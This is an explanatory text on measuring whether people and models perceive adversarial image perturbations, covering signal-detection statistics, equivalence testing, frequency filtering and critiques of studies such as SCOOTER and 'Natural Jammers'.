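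When researchers do test people, the result depends on what they ask. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 349 people were asked to name handwritten digits, some of which had been altered. When the alteration covered no more than about 14% of the pixels, people named about 90% of the digits correctly, only slightly fewer than for unaltered digits. This shows that the original labels still held, but not that the alteration was invisible, although the researchers concluded that it was, as Zhou and Firestone (2019) point out in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. Someone who sees stray specks on a 6 will still call it a 6. To find out whether judges can see a change, an evaluator has to ask them to find it.

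### Hits, false alarms and d-prime

The simplest detection test shows a judge one image at a time and asks whether it has been altered. The *hit rate* is the share of altered images that the judge calls altered, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of unaltered images that the judge calls altered. The two rates have to be read together, because a judge who calls every image altered has a hit rate of 100%. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that people identified 42% of altered images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. The 27.4% hit rate would mean people were guessing if they also called 27% of unaltered images altered, but it would mean they could see some of the alterations quite well if their false-alarm rate was only 2%.

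The standard model of such judgments assumes that each look at an image gives the judge an impression of how altered it seems. The impression varies from one look to the next, and the judge says "altered" when it exceeds a personal cut-off. Altering an image raises the average impression. The sensitivity measure *d-prime*, written $d'$, is the size of this rise in standard deviations:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

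Sensitivity is $d' = z(H) - z(F)$, where $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. With 60% hits and 40% false alarms, $z(0.60) = 0.253$ and $z(0.40) = -0.253$, so $d'$ is about 0.51. A cautious judge and a suspicious judge may have different hit rates but the same $d'$.

In a *two-choice test*, the judge sees an altered and an unaltered image and picks the altered one. The judge's personal cut-off no longer matters, because the judge can pick whichever image seems more altered. The expected accuracy is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ converts a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. A $d'$ of 0.51 gives about 64%.

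| Hits | False alarms | $d'$ | Correct in a two-choice test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 27% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 64% |
| 80% | 60% | 0.59 | 66% |
| 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 86% |

A hit rate of 80% is weak evidence that a judge can perceive a feature if the judge's false alarm rate is 60%. The just noticeable difference is usually set at the level where judges are correct 75% of the time, which corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.95.

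Small differences take many trials to detect. If judges would be right with probability $p$ in the long run, the number of trials that gives an 80% chance of a significant result (80% *power*), at the usual 5% level, is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2.$$

The formula gives about 195 trials for a true rate of 60% correct, about 780 for 55%, and about 4,900 for 52%. A test with 400 trials would detect a true rate of 55% only about half the time. The formula assumes that trials are independent, but judges differ in eyesight and images differ in difficulty, so 780 trials from two people looking at ten pictures provide much less evidence than 780 spread over many people and pictures.

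*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (2022) describes a careful test of this kind. People saw two images in sequence and had up to ten seconds to say whether they were completely identical. The altered image came first as often as second, and guessing or favoring one answer would score 50% on average. The researchers estimated both true and false detections. Every tenth trial showed two obviously different pictures, which made inattentive people easy to spot.

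### Viewing conditions

A $d'$ applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. To limit people to a first glance, experimenters show a picture for a fraction of a second and then cover it with patterned noise, called a *mask*. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* uses 50 and 200 milliseconds and treats 50 as close to the limit of conscious perception. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* uses six durations between 8.3 and 267 milliseconds. A judge who can look for ten seconds may still find a change that people miss at these durations.

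Experimenters can fix the screen and viewing distance in a laboratory, but they have much less control over these conditions in online studies. For example, in the laboratory study *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues seated people 61 centimetres from the screen, where each picture covered 14.2 degrees of the visual field. They also noticed that a perturbation can look stronger in dark regions of a picture.

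Side-by-side comparison makes small differences easier to see. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared 31 pairs of images, always with the original on the left. They answered 1 for no perceptible difference, 2 for a perceptible difference that was not annoying, and 3 for an annoying one. The average was below 2 for perturbations of up to 8/255 and above 2.5 for 16/255 and 32/255. An average of 1.8, for example, would still mean that many people saw a difference. Because everyone knew which image was altered, the ratings measure how strong the difference looked, not whether people could have found it unaided.

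If judges cannot find a change even when they see the original alongside it, that is strong evidence that people cannot perceive it. But judges in most evaluations never see the original, so showing them single images is a better test of what they will miss.

Practice can also help. In one of Zhou and Firestone's experiments, people matched images that looked like television static to the objects that a network had "recognised" in them, and their accuracy rose over the session. *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks* measured such learning by testing people before and after four training sessions with noisy pictures. It used an *adaptive staircase*, in which the computer makes the task harder after correct answers and easier after errors, so that most trials fall near the person's threshold. If judges will rate thousands of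 images, an evaluator should measure their thresholds again after some practice.

### Detection at different perturbation sizes

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested 330 people online with bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Participants first saw an unaltered image and one perturbed at 8/255, then an example at 1/255 to warn them that the task could be hard. Each person judged 50 images, made from ten photographs in five versions: the original and perturbations of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

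People almost always missed the smallest perturbation and did poorly at 2/255. They identified a majority of the altered images at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. Under a standard set of attacks, an ordinary network's accuracy on bird photographs fell from 73.7% on clean images to 0.15% at 1/255 and zero at 2/255. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy therefore occurred at perturbation sizes that people tended to miss.

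The 80% figure is a hit rate. It would give a $d'$ of 2.1 with 10% false alarms, but only 1.1 with 40%. Redgrave and Czajka also recorded how often people called the originals altered, which is the false alarm rate needed to calculate $d'$. Participants had seen examples and saw each photograph five times, which probably made detection easier than in an ordinary evaluation.

Other studies have found quite different detection rates at similar perturbation sizes. The 27.4% in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* was for 8/255, where Redgrave and Czajka found more than 80%. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), people could not distinguish two kinds of perturbation from clean images at ε = 12, but detected about 60% at ε = 16. These studies differ in their pictures, instructions and false-alarm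 rates, but the perturbation method also matters. In a second test, *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* showed people 40 images from four attacks, all at 16/255, and asked them to select the 20 most perturbed. They selected 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from each of two others. These figures show that visibility can vary a lot at the same ε, but because everyone had to select half the images, they only rank the attacks and do not measure how many alterations people could see.

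#### When a small perturbation changes what people see

Robustness tests commonly allow perturbations of up to 8/255 and count every changed answer as the model's error, assuming that people would still give the original answer. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes two pictures for which this assumption failed. He attacked an unusually robust model until it classified a house as a road and a sea as a mountain, then showed the altered pictures to a lecture audience with a short list of possible labels. The audience mostly agreed with the model. This shows that people's answers can change along with the model's, but two selected pictures and a restricted list of labels are too little evidence to estimate how often this happens.

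In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that small perturbations strongly changed which category people reported if they came from robust models, which are trained on perturbed inputs. Perturbations of similar size from ordinary models left people's answers largely stable. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) also reports that images from common attacks fool people, so the label used for scoring no longer matches what people see. Evaluators should therefore have people relabel the altered images before counting a model's changed answers as errors, especially if the model is robust.

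Fort's note is mainly about a programming error in another group's attack code. The code was supposed to keep the perturbation within 8/255, but each round of the attack started from the previous round's output. Over 20 rounds the perturbation could reach 160/255, which people can plainly see. Measuring the perturbation in the finished files takes little time and would have caught the error.

### Showing that a difference is negligible

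To call a feature hidden, an evaluator needs evidence that judges do not perceive it, and a non-significant difference does not provide that. Suppose people rate images on a scale from −2 to +2, and the originals score 0.4 points higher than the altered images, with a standard error of 0.3. The difference is 1.3 standard errors, so it is not significant. But the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.89, so the data are consistent with both no difference and a large one. Testing fewer people widens the interval, which makes a non-significant result more likely even when judges do perceive the alteration.

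An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that there is a difference large enough to matter, and requires evidence to reject it. The evaluator decides in advance on a margin, such as 0.2 points, below which a difference does not matter. The evaluator then runs two tests, one to reject the possibility that the true difference is above +0.2 and one to reject the possibility that it is below −0.2. If both succeed, the evaluator can conclude that the difference lies within the margin. Statisticians call this procedure *two one-sided tests*.

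A difference can be statistically significant and still pass. Take a difference of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05:

- It is 2 standard errors above zero, which is significant (p ≈ 0.046).
- It is also 2 standard errors below the upper limit of 0.2 (one-sided p ≈ 0.023).
- It is 6 standard errors above the lower limit of −0.2.

The ratings are therefore equivalent within the 0.2-point margin, even though people respond slightly differently to the altered images. Both findings can hold because one test checks whether the difference is smaller than the margin, and the other checks whether there is any difference at all. This is enough for someone who only needs the ratings to stay within 0.2 points of each other, but it does not support the claim that nobody perceives the change.

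The same approach works for a two-choice test. If judges are guessing, the test needs a little over 600 trials to have an 80% chance of showing that their accuracy is below 55%.

#### SCOOTER

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) applied equivalence testing to images altered without any limit on ε. These attacks may recolour a whole wall or redraw the background, as long as the result looks unmodified, so perturbation size does not indicate whether they succeed. The researchers tested six attacks with 346 participants, using a separate group for each attack.

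The researchers screened out people whose ratings would be of little use. Participants had all told the recruitment service that they were fluent in English and not colour-blind, but they also had to pass two tests. The colour-vision test required them to identify all five images, and the comprehension test required them to pick the modified image in at least five of six pairs. Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 17 failed the colour-vision test and 16 failed the comprehension test. The researchers suspect that carelessness caused some of the colour-vision failures.

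Each remaining participant rated 50 original and 50 altered photographs, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). To check attention, the researchers added three heavily distorted images and three containing a written instruction to choose a particular answer, and they excluded anyone who failed two or more of these six checks. They analysed the ratings with a statistical model that accounts for each person having seen a random selection of photographs.

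They set the margin at 0.2 points, based on how much the average ratings of original photographs varied in simulated samples from the first three experiments. This means that they did not fix the margin before collecting those data, as the method ideally requires. It hardly matters here, because the differences were so large:

| Attack | How it alters the photograph | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, originals | Difference | Altered images GPT-4o flagged |
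|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | shifts hue and saturation | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 89% |
| cAdv | recolours it with a colourisation model | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 90% |
| Natural Color Fool | recolours regions with colours from real scenes | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 95% |
| DiffAttack | edits an image generator's internal version of it | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 89% |
| AdvPP | generates a similar picture that misleads the classifier | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 29% |
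| ACA | searches an image generator for a related picture | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 61% |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. Failing does not by itself prove that people can see a change, since a very small study would fail even if they couldn't. But here the smallest difference is more than five times the equivalence margin, which shows that people can see the changes.

The original photographs all came from one pool, yet their ratings averaged 1.03 in one group and 0.59 in another. People who saw the subtler AdvPP images apparently became suspicious of every image, and they took about 23 minutes, compared with 18 or 19 in most of the other groups. A rating of 0.6 can therefore mean different things in different studies, so an evaluator should compare altered images only with originals rated by the same people.

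Because one human study costs about £215, Fazlija and colleagues tested whether the vision-language model GPT-4o could screen images first. It rated each image separately on the same scale, and a full set of 2,966 images cost about $5. It rated 96% of the originals as real and flagged roughly 90% of the altered images from four attacks. It flagged only 29% of the AdvPP images, and its average rating for them was on the "real" side of the scale, while people's average rating was on the "modified" side. If GPT-4o flags most of an attack's images, the evaluator can probably drop the claim of imperceptibility without paying for a study. If it does not, people still have to judge the images, because the model can miss changes that people notice.

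Automatic quality scores did worse. Their combined ranking put Natural Color Fool first, although it had the largest difference in people's ratings. TOPIQ, the score that agreed best with people, rarely correlated above 0.3 with their ratings of individual images.

These results apply to attacks on one robustly trained classifier, and the researchers suggest that its training may have forced the attacks to make more obvious changes. Attacks on a weaker classifier might succeed with subtler ones. Participants also used different screens and had a median age of 29, but neither fact makes it likely that differences of one to three points on a five-point scale would disappear elsewhere.

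### Influence without noticing

The tests so far have asked people about the alteration itself. An unnoticed perturbation might also influence what people say about a picture's content, shifting their labels and ratings without anyone suspecting a cause. Researchers have disagreed about whether this happens since 2018, partly because their experiments tested different things.

Elsayed and colleagues took pictures from pairs of categories, such as cats and dogs, and perturbed them so that ten networks would mistake one for the other. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and pressed a button to choose between the two categories. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, so that it was equally strong but no longer lined up with the picture. The upright perturbations fooled two further networks 57–89% of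 the time, while the inverted ones changed fewer than 1.5% of those networks' answers.

People also made more errors with the upright perturbations, by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points. In another condition, people had to choose between two answers that were both wrong. For example, they saw a picture of an aeroplane, perturbed towards "dog", and had to choose between cat and dog. They chose the perturbation's target more than half the time.

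This is good evidence that such perturbations can push people towards a particular category at a glance, but not that they can do so unnoticed, because the researchers deliberately made them large enough to notice, at 32/255 and 40/255. When another 50 people looked at the cats and dogs with no time limit, they still misidentified 13.5% of the pictures with upright perturbations and 8.9% of the controls. The later paper that reports this result notes that the perturbations may simply have covered parts of the animal that people needed to see.

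#### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone tested whether people could predict a network's mistakes. Across eight experiments, 1,800 participants saw patterns or altered pictures that a network had misclassified, and in most of the experiments they guessed which label it had given. In the first experiment, with two labels to choose from, they picked the network's label for 74% of the abstract patterns. In another, with 48 labels, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

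Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found the agreement much weaker than the 88% suggests. That figure counts everyone who matched the network on at least two of the 48 images, plus half of those who matched it on exactly one. Participants guessing at random would have scored about 45% on this measure. The average participant agreed with the network on 10% of the images, compared with the 2% expected from guessing.

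Dujmović and colleagues then changed the wrong answers people could choose. One pattern, which a network labels a volcano, contains a fluorescent orange curve. "Volcano" is easy to guess when the other options are random, but a lighter, a missile and a table lamp fit the curve about as well. When ten patterns were shown with such alternatives, agreement with the network fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, where guessing would give 25%. For static-like images that the researchers generated themselves, agreement was at chance.

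This reply is convincing about the size of the effect. People can sometimes guess a network's answer from colours and shapes, and how often they succeed depends heavily on the other answers available. But the exchange provides little evidence about unnoticed influence, since people could easily see most of the patterns. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that people could decipher images with tiny changes spread across every pixel.

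#### Small perturbations with unlimited time

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested perturbations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255 with no time limit. People saw two versions of one picture and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Since both versions showed the same thing, its obvious content could not decide the answer. Three experiments had about 390 participants each, who made 96 choices apiece:

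| Picture | The two versions | Choices in the predicted direction, above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A cat | one perturbed to be more cat-like for networks, one less | 3–5 points |
| Something else | one perturbed towards "cat", one with the same perturbation mirrored | 5–7 points |
| Something else | one perturbed towards one category, one towards another | 5–7 points |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals across all four sizes. Each design leaves open a different alternative explanation. In the first, a perturbation might make a picture more cat-like just by sharpening it. In the second, people might choose the more distorted version. A control experiment found that the unmirrored perturbations did look more distorted, but that this did not explain the choices. The third design avoids both problems, because people chose differently from the same pair depending on which category the question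 named. Its weakness is that people may interpret a strange question like "which of these omelettes looks more like a cat?" in different ways.

The effect was reliable even at a perturbation size of 2/255, but small. In the third experiment, people chose in the predicted direction 52% of the time at that size, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to create the perturbations. The first experiment in the 2023 paper is the 2018 experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence for the effect in brief viewing. However, the 2023 paper repeats the third experiment's design with new participants and perturbations from two other types of network, and people chose in the predicted direction 51.5% and 52.5% of the time.

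It is less clear whether this influence was unnoticed, because the researchers did not ask the same people, for the same pairs, whether they could see a difference. To settle the question, an experiment would need to measure both people's choices and their ability to detect the perturbation in the same session. If they detected it 50% of the time and still chose in the predicted direction 52% of the time, the influence would be unnoticed in a strict sense.

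Above-chance choices still show that some information about the perturbation reached the judge. The earlier argument about two models that no judge can tell apart depends on people's responses being entirely unaffected by the hidden part of an input. That is very nearly true of ordinary labels for perturbations of 2/255, since people made relatively few errors when classifying single images even at 16/255.

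Features that people cannot perceive are more likely to affect their judgments when they choose the better of two almost identical outputs, because there are few other differences to influence the choice. If such a feature raises the rate at which judges choose one output from 50% to 52%, it barely affects any single choice. Over 10,000 comparisons, however, the shift amounts to four standard errors, which is enough to make one of two equally good models look better. Veerabadran and colleagues asked people about resemblance to cats and bottles, so a similar effect on judgments of quality would need a separate test. An evaluator can run one by having people compare perturbed and unperturbed versions of the same output.

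## Altering ordinary inputs to find what moves the model

An evaluator who knows what judges can perceive still has to find out what the model uses, by changing something in a real input and checking whether the output changes. Ordinary test sets rarely contain two inputs that look the same and differ only in their hidden part, so the evaluator has to make such pairs. In the earlier notation, the evaluator turns $(v, h)$ into $(v, h')$ and compares $f(v, h)$ with $f(v, h')$.

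For images, the procedure is:

1. Save each picture as the model receives it, after resizing and cropping. Resizing may erase an alteration made before it.
2. Change one property, and measure the finished file to see what else changed.
3. Ask judges to tell the two versions apart in a two-choice test. If they can, the experiment still shows what the model uses, but not that it uses something hidden.
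4. Give the model both versions. Record its answer and, where the software provides it, the probability of that answer, which can move a long way before the answer changes.
5. Give the model the unaltered picture twice, and once more after the same software has opened and saved it without the alteration. These runs show how often answers change anyway.

Accuracy alone can understate how much an alteration changes a model's answers. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 pictures, an alteration makes 60 right answers wrong and 55 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, although at least 115 answers changed.

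### Filtering by frequency

A picture is mathematically equal to a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own direction, strength and number of cycles across the picture. Patterns with few cycles make up broad areas such as sky, and patterns with many cycles make up edges, hair and grain. The Fourier transform computes the strength and position of every pattern, so software can remove some of them and rebuild the picture from the rest:

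1. Compute the Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}(x)$ of each colour channel and arrange the result with the lowest frequencies in the centre.
2. Multiply it by a circular mask $M_r$, which is 1 within a radius $r$ of the centre and 0 outside.
3. Apply the inverse transform, and clip any values that fall outside the permitted range.

$$\tilde{x}_r = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M_r \cdot \mathcal{F}(x)\big)$$

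This is a low-pass filter. Using $1 - M_r$ instead keeps only the high-frequency detail. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 50 keeps about 16% of the numbers in the transform. The remaining patterns have up to 50 cycles across the picture, so the finest stripes repeat about every 4.5 pixels. The sharp edge of the mask leaves faint ripples beside outlines, and repeating the test with a gradual cut-off helps check whether the model is responding to them.

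The idea that networks depend on fine detail people cannot see owes much to *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019). The researchers split photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into low- and high-frequency parts at a radius of 12. They displayed eight for which a network recognised the object in the high-frequency part, which looks like almost nothing to a person, but failed on the low-frequency part, which looks nearly identical to the original.

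Eight selected pictures cannot show how common this is, and fine detail plays a smaller role in the paper's other results. A network trained only on the low-frequency parts of pictures classified 75% of ordinary test pictures correctly. One trained only on the high-frequency parts got 10%, the same as guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the second network, because ordinary pictures are full of coarse patterns that were missing from its training data. The researchers also tested an object detector on 5,000 photographs. Filtering lowered its overall score from 35.6% to 27.5%, but in 1,684 photographs the detector recognised some objects better, for no reason that people could see.

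The paper assumes, without testing it, that people perceive only the low-frequency part. This is doubtful, because a person sitting 60 centimetres from an ordinary screen can resolve single pixels. Even the finest stripes a file can hold are therefore visible if their contrast is strong, though many fine features are too faint to see.

Later work also showed that networks have no fixed preference for fine detail. For *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) built four artificial datasets, and in each, one class contained only frequencies from a single band. The network learned that class first every time, whether its band was the lowest or the highest. On photographs, the researchers removed one frequency at a time and recorded how much the network's error on a class increased. When they kept only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most,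 the network still recognised pictures of a container ship and a Siamese cat. It also tended to give those two answers for pictures of other things that kept only the same frequencies. Removing frequencies one by one is useful for searching when an evaluator has no particular suspicion, but it can miss frequencies that matter only in combination.

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) compared people and networks by adding noise instead of removing detail. They showed 14 people and 76 networks grey, low-contrast photographs with noise in one frequency band at a time, and measured how strong the noise had to be to reduce accuracy to 50%. People were vulnerable to noise in a band about one octave (a doubling of frequency) wide, centred on about 40 cycles per picture and running from roughly 28 to 56. The networks'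 bands were about two to four octaves wide and extended to both lower and higher frequencies. Coarse noise can therefore disrupt a network while people recognise the object as easily as before, and a low-pass filter would not reveal this.

These figures describe what people rely on to recognise objects, which is narrower than what they can see. They still matter when choosing a filter's radius, because a radius of 50 cuts into the band people rely on and a radius of 30 removes nearly all of it. If a model's answer changes at a radius of 30, the cause may be the loss of detail that people need too.

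### Re-encoding, cropping and graded doses

To test whether a model responds to compression traces, an evaluator saves each picture at several JPEG quality settings and gives the model these versions, with a losslessly saved copy as the control. Uncompressed originals give a cleaner test, because an original that is already a JPEG carries traces of its earlier compression.

A small crop cuts a few pixels from each edge and enlarges the rest to the original size. This removes whatever was at the border, moves everything else by a pixel or so, and leaves new resizing marks. Painting over the border without resizing tests only the effect of removing the border content, and repeating the crop with several interpolation methods shows whether the resizing marks matter.

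Testing a distortion at several strengths is more informative than testing it at one. The evaluator can start below the judges' threshold, continue well above it, and plot the judges' accuracy and the model's share of changed answers on the same axis. If the model's curve rises above its control level while the judges are still guessing, the model is using a hidden feature. The model's curve may not rise steadily, so a test at one strength can miss an effect that a weaker distortion would have revealed. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) changed the contrast of 50 pictures and found that the embeddings of four image encoders were slightly closer to the original at level 10 than at level 5.

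### A worked example: Natural Jammers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, used several of these alterations to argue that hidden features can mislead a model on unaltered photographs. They began by comparing two versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, one trained normally and one trained to resist perturbations with a total size of up to 1. Total size here is the square root of the summed squared changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, so this limit is not comparable with the per-pixel ε used so far. A perturbation of size 1 spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel colour picture would change each value by about two-thirds of 1/255.

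Each of 50,000 test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, falls into one of four groups:

| | Robust model right | Robust model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model right** | 33,071 (66.1%) | 5,002 (10.0%) |
| **Standard model wrong** | 2,140 (4.3%) | 9,787 (19.6%) |

The standard model is more accurate overall than the robust model (76.1% against 70.4%), but it gets 2,140 pictures wrong that the robust model gets right. Zhang and colleagues call these pictures *jammed* because, in their account, non-robust features favor the wrong answer and outweigh the visible content. They call the 5,002 pictures that only the standard model gets right *spurious* because they attribute those right answers to non-robust features.

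If this is correct, removing fine detail should help on the jammed pictures and hurt on the spurious ones. The researchers filtered the pictures at a range of radii and tested the standard model again:

| Pictures | Accuracy before filtering | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Only the robust model was right | 0% | 31.8% (radius 50) |
| Only the standard model was right | 100% | 23.7% (radius 30) |
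| Both were right | 100% | 85.1% (radius 50) |

The pattern fits the prediction, but the way the researchers chose the groups would produce some of it even if the prediction were wrong. The standard model got all the jammed pictures wrong, so their score starts at 0% and any alteration that changes answers can only raise it, while the score for the spurious pictures starts at 100% and can only fall. If many pictures in both groups were close calls, almost any alteration would move the two scores towards each other. The standard model's average confidence was only 52% on the jammed pictures, compared with 66% on the spurious ones, which suggests that many of the jammed pictures were close calls.

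A second standard ResNet-50 with different random starting weights would provide the missing baseline. The two standard models would also disagree on some pictures, and the evaluator could filter those that only the second model got right. If about 32% of them recovered too, robustness would not explain the result. Zhang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

Filtering is also a poor remedy. At a radius of 50, it corrects about 680 jammed pictures but spoils about 4,900 that both models had got right.

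#### Grafting fine detail onto another picture

The next experiment asked whether the misleading detail works on its own, like a sticker that fools the model wherever someone puts it. The researchers combined the low-frequency part of a picture $x_c$ that both models got right with the high-frequency part of a jammed picture $x_j$:

$$x_{\text{hybrid}} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M_{50} \cdot \mathcal{F}(x_c) + (1 - M_{50}) \cdot \mathcal{F}(x_j)\big).$$

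The standard model gave the hybrid the jammed picture's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases, averaged over five random pairings, compared with 0.1% for guessing evenly among 1,000 categories. As a control, the researchers split jammed pictures into their two parts and recombined each picture's own parts. Of these, 99.9% kept their wrong label, so the procedure was not destroying the effect.

This is good evidence against the sticker idea. Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that the fine detail misleads the model only when it lines up precisely with the coarse structure of its own picture. The experiment does not isolate alignment, because the hybrid replaces the whole coarse structure with one that strongly supports the right answer. It also includes the 68% of jammed pictures that stayed wrong after filtering, and there is little reason to expect their fine detail to cause the error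 in a hybrid. A more direct test would use only the pictures that filtering corrected and shift their fine detail by a pixel or two against their own coarse structure. If alignment matters, even that small shift should correct many of the answers.

#### A small crop changes which pictures fail

When the researchers cropped 2% from the pictures and ran both models again, 738 of the 2,140 jammed pictures, about a third, were no longer jammed. But 873 others became jammed, so the total rose slightly to 2,275. With crops of 4%, 6% and 8%, the total stayed between 2,268 and 2,291, but fewer of the original 2,140 remained jammed with each larger crop. In a related test, the standard model also recovered on jammed pictures with each of six interpolation methods, and when the researchers painted over a 2% border instead of cropping it. The resizing marks of one particular method therefore cannot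 explain the recovery.

The total alone would suggest that the crop had done nothing, even though the model no longer failed on a third of the original 2,140 pictures. Following only those pictures would make the crop look effective, because it would miss the new failures on other pictures. If a developer collects the pictures on which a model fails, applies a fix and tests on the same pictures, the fix will probably look effective even if it only moves the failures elsewhere. Testing on a fresh sample or the whole test set avoids this.

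Zhang and colleagues attribute the stable total to how the model and the data fit together. A simpler explanation, which predicts much the same numbers, is that a few per cent of pictures lie close to the boundary between two answers and any small change reshuffles them. Either way, whether a picture is jammed does not depend on the picture alone, because jammed groups from different network architectures typically shared less than 15% of their combined pictures.

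### What a robust model can show about human perception

*Natural Jammers* describes non-robust features as imperceptible to people, but the study used a robust model in place of human observers and had no people look at the images. How much this matters depends on whether a robust model responds to the same things as a person.

Gaziv and colleagues found that small perturbations generated using robust models change what people report seeing, while similar ones generated using ordinary models mostly do not. This is some evidence that a person's answer is more likely to change when a robust model's does than when an ordinary model's does.

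But robust training only teaches a model to ignore small changes, which is not the same as teaching it to ignore what people cannot perceive. A robust model may ignore the texture of a bird's feathers, which anyone can see, because a small perturbation could disturb it. In some of the 5,002 "spurious" pictures, the standard model may have used visible detail that the robust model had learned to ignore. The filtering result cannot rule this out, because a radius of 30 removes most of the band that people rely on.

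Subramanian and colleagues found that robust training moved networks further from people in one respect. The more of it a network had received, the wider its band of sensitivity to noise became, when it was already too wide. An appendix also lists a robust ResNet-50 with the same training limit as the one in *Natural Jammers* among the networks that could not recognise half of the grey, low-contrast photographs even without noise. People recognised well over 80%. (The main text gives a bandwidth for that network anyway, so the paper contradicts itself on this point.)

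The comparison shows that two models with different training fail on different pictures, so it is an easy way to select pictures for closer study. To show that a hidden feature is responsible, an evaluator would filter the selected pictures at several radii, find the strongest filter that judges cannot detect, and count how many of the model's answers change under that filter. Judges would very likely notice the blur at a radius of 50 on a 224-pixel picture.

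### Asking vision-language models what they notice

Vision-language models can answer questions about pictures, so researchers can ask a model directly whether it detects a difference between two images. Chen and colleagues tested twenty models from 2024 and early 2025 this way, using 489,065 altered images made from 21,598 originals. Each model received an original and an altered version, with a question such as whether there was a noticeable difference in contrast. The software raised the distortion level until the model answered yes at three levels in a row, and a separate language model discarded answers whose explanation contradicted the "yes".

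For comparison, twelve people in a laboratory watched a screen alternate between the two versions of the picture and found the lowest level at which it seemed to flicker. The table gives average thresholds, and a lower number means a fainter distortion was enough. The highest level is 50, except for JPEG compression, where it is 100.

| Distortion | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | InternVL2.5-78B |
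|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Noise | 2.2 | 7.8 | 8.7 | 17.5 |
| Contrast | 3.4 | 15.0 | 15.6 | 20.4 |
| Colour saturation | 4.2 | 9.7 | 8.9 | 17.5 |
| Faint text watermark | 1.7 | 25.2 | 20.4 | 28.7 |
| JPEG compression | 52.7 | 41.3 | 44.4 | 46.4 |

People noticed fainter changes than the models in most rows, often by a wide margin. The near tie on blur means little, because the scale starts at 1 and even the weakest blur was apparently easy to notice. JPEG compression is a real exception, since GPT-4o reported it at a quality of about 60, while people saw flicker only once quality fell to about 48.

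People saw the two versions alternate in the same place, which makes a small change stand out as movement, whereas the models had to compare two separate pictures. This probably exaggerates the human advantage. Naming the distortion in the question, instead of asking about differences in general, also lowered the thresholds of four models by an average of 38% for blur and 68% for banding (visible steps in what should be a smooth gradient).

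A threshold based only on "yes" answers, like a hit rate without a false-alarm rate, cannot separate sensitivity from a tendency to answer "yes". In a pilot test with contrast changes too small for people to see, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B reported a difference in 75% of comparisons, while the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B reported none. The small model may detect smaller changes, or it may answer "yes" to almost anything. Testing it on pairs of identical pictures would show which explanation is right, but the study does not report any such pairs.

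### The blurred rose

In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed seven models four copies of a rose in a row, with a "1% Gaussian blur" applied to the edge of the third. They told each model to pick one at random and did not ask about the blur. Each model made 50 picks with English instructions and 50 with Chinese ones. Random picking would select each rose about 12 or 13 times in each set of 50.

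| Model | Picks of the blurred rose, English | Picks of the blurred rose, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44 | 50 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 36 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30 | 32 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 28 | 25 |
| GPT-5.1 | 25 | fewer than 10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 26 |
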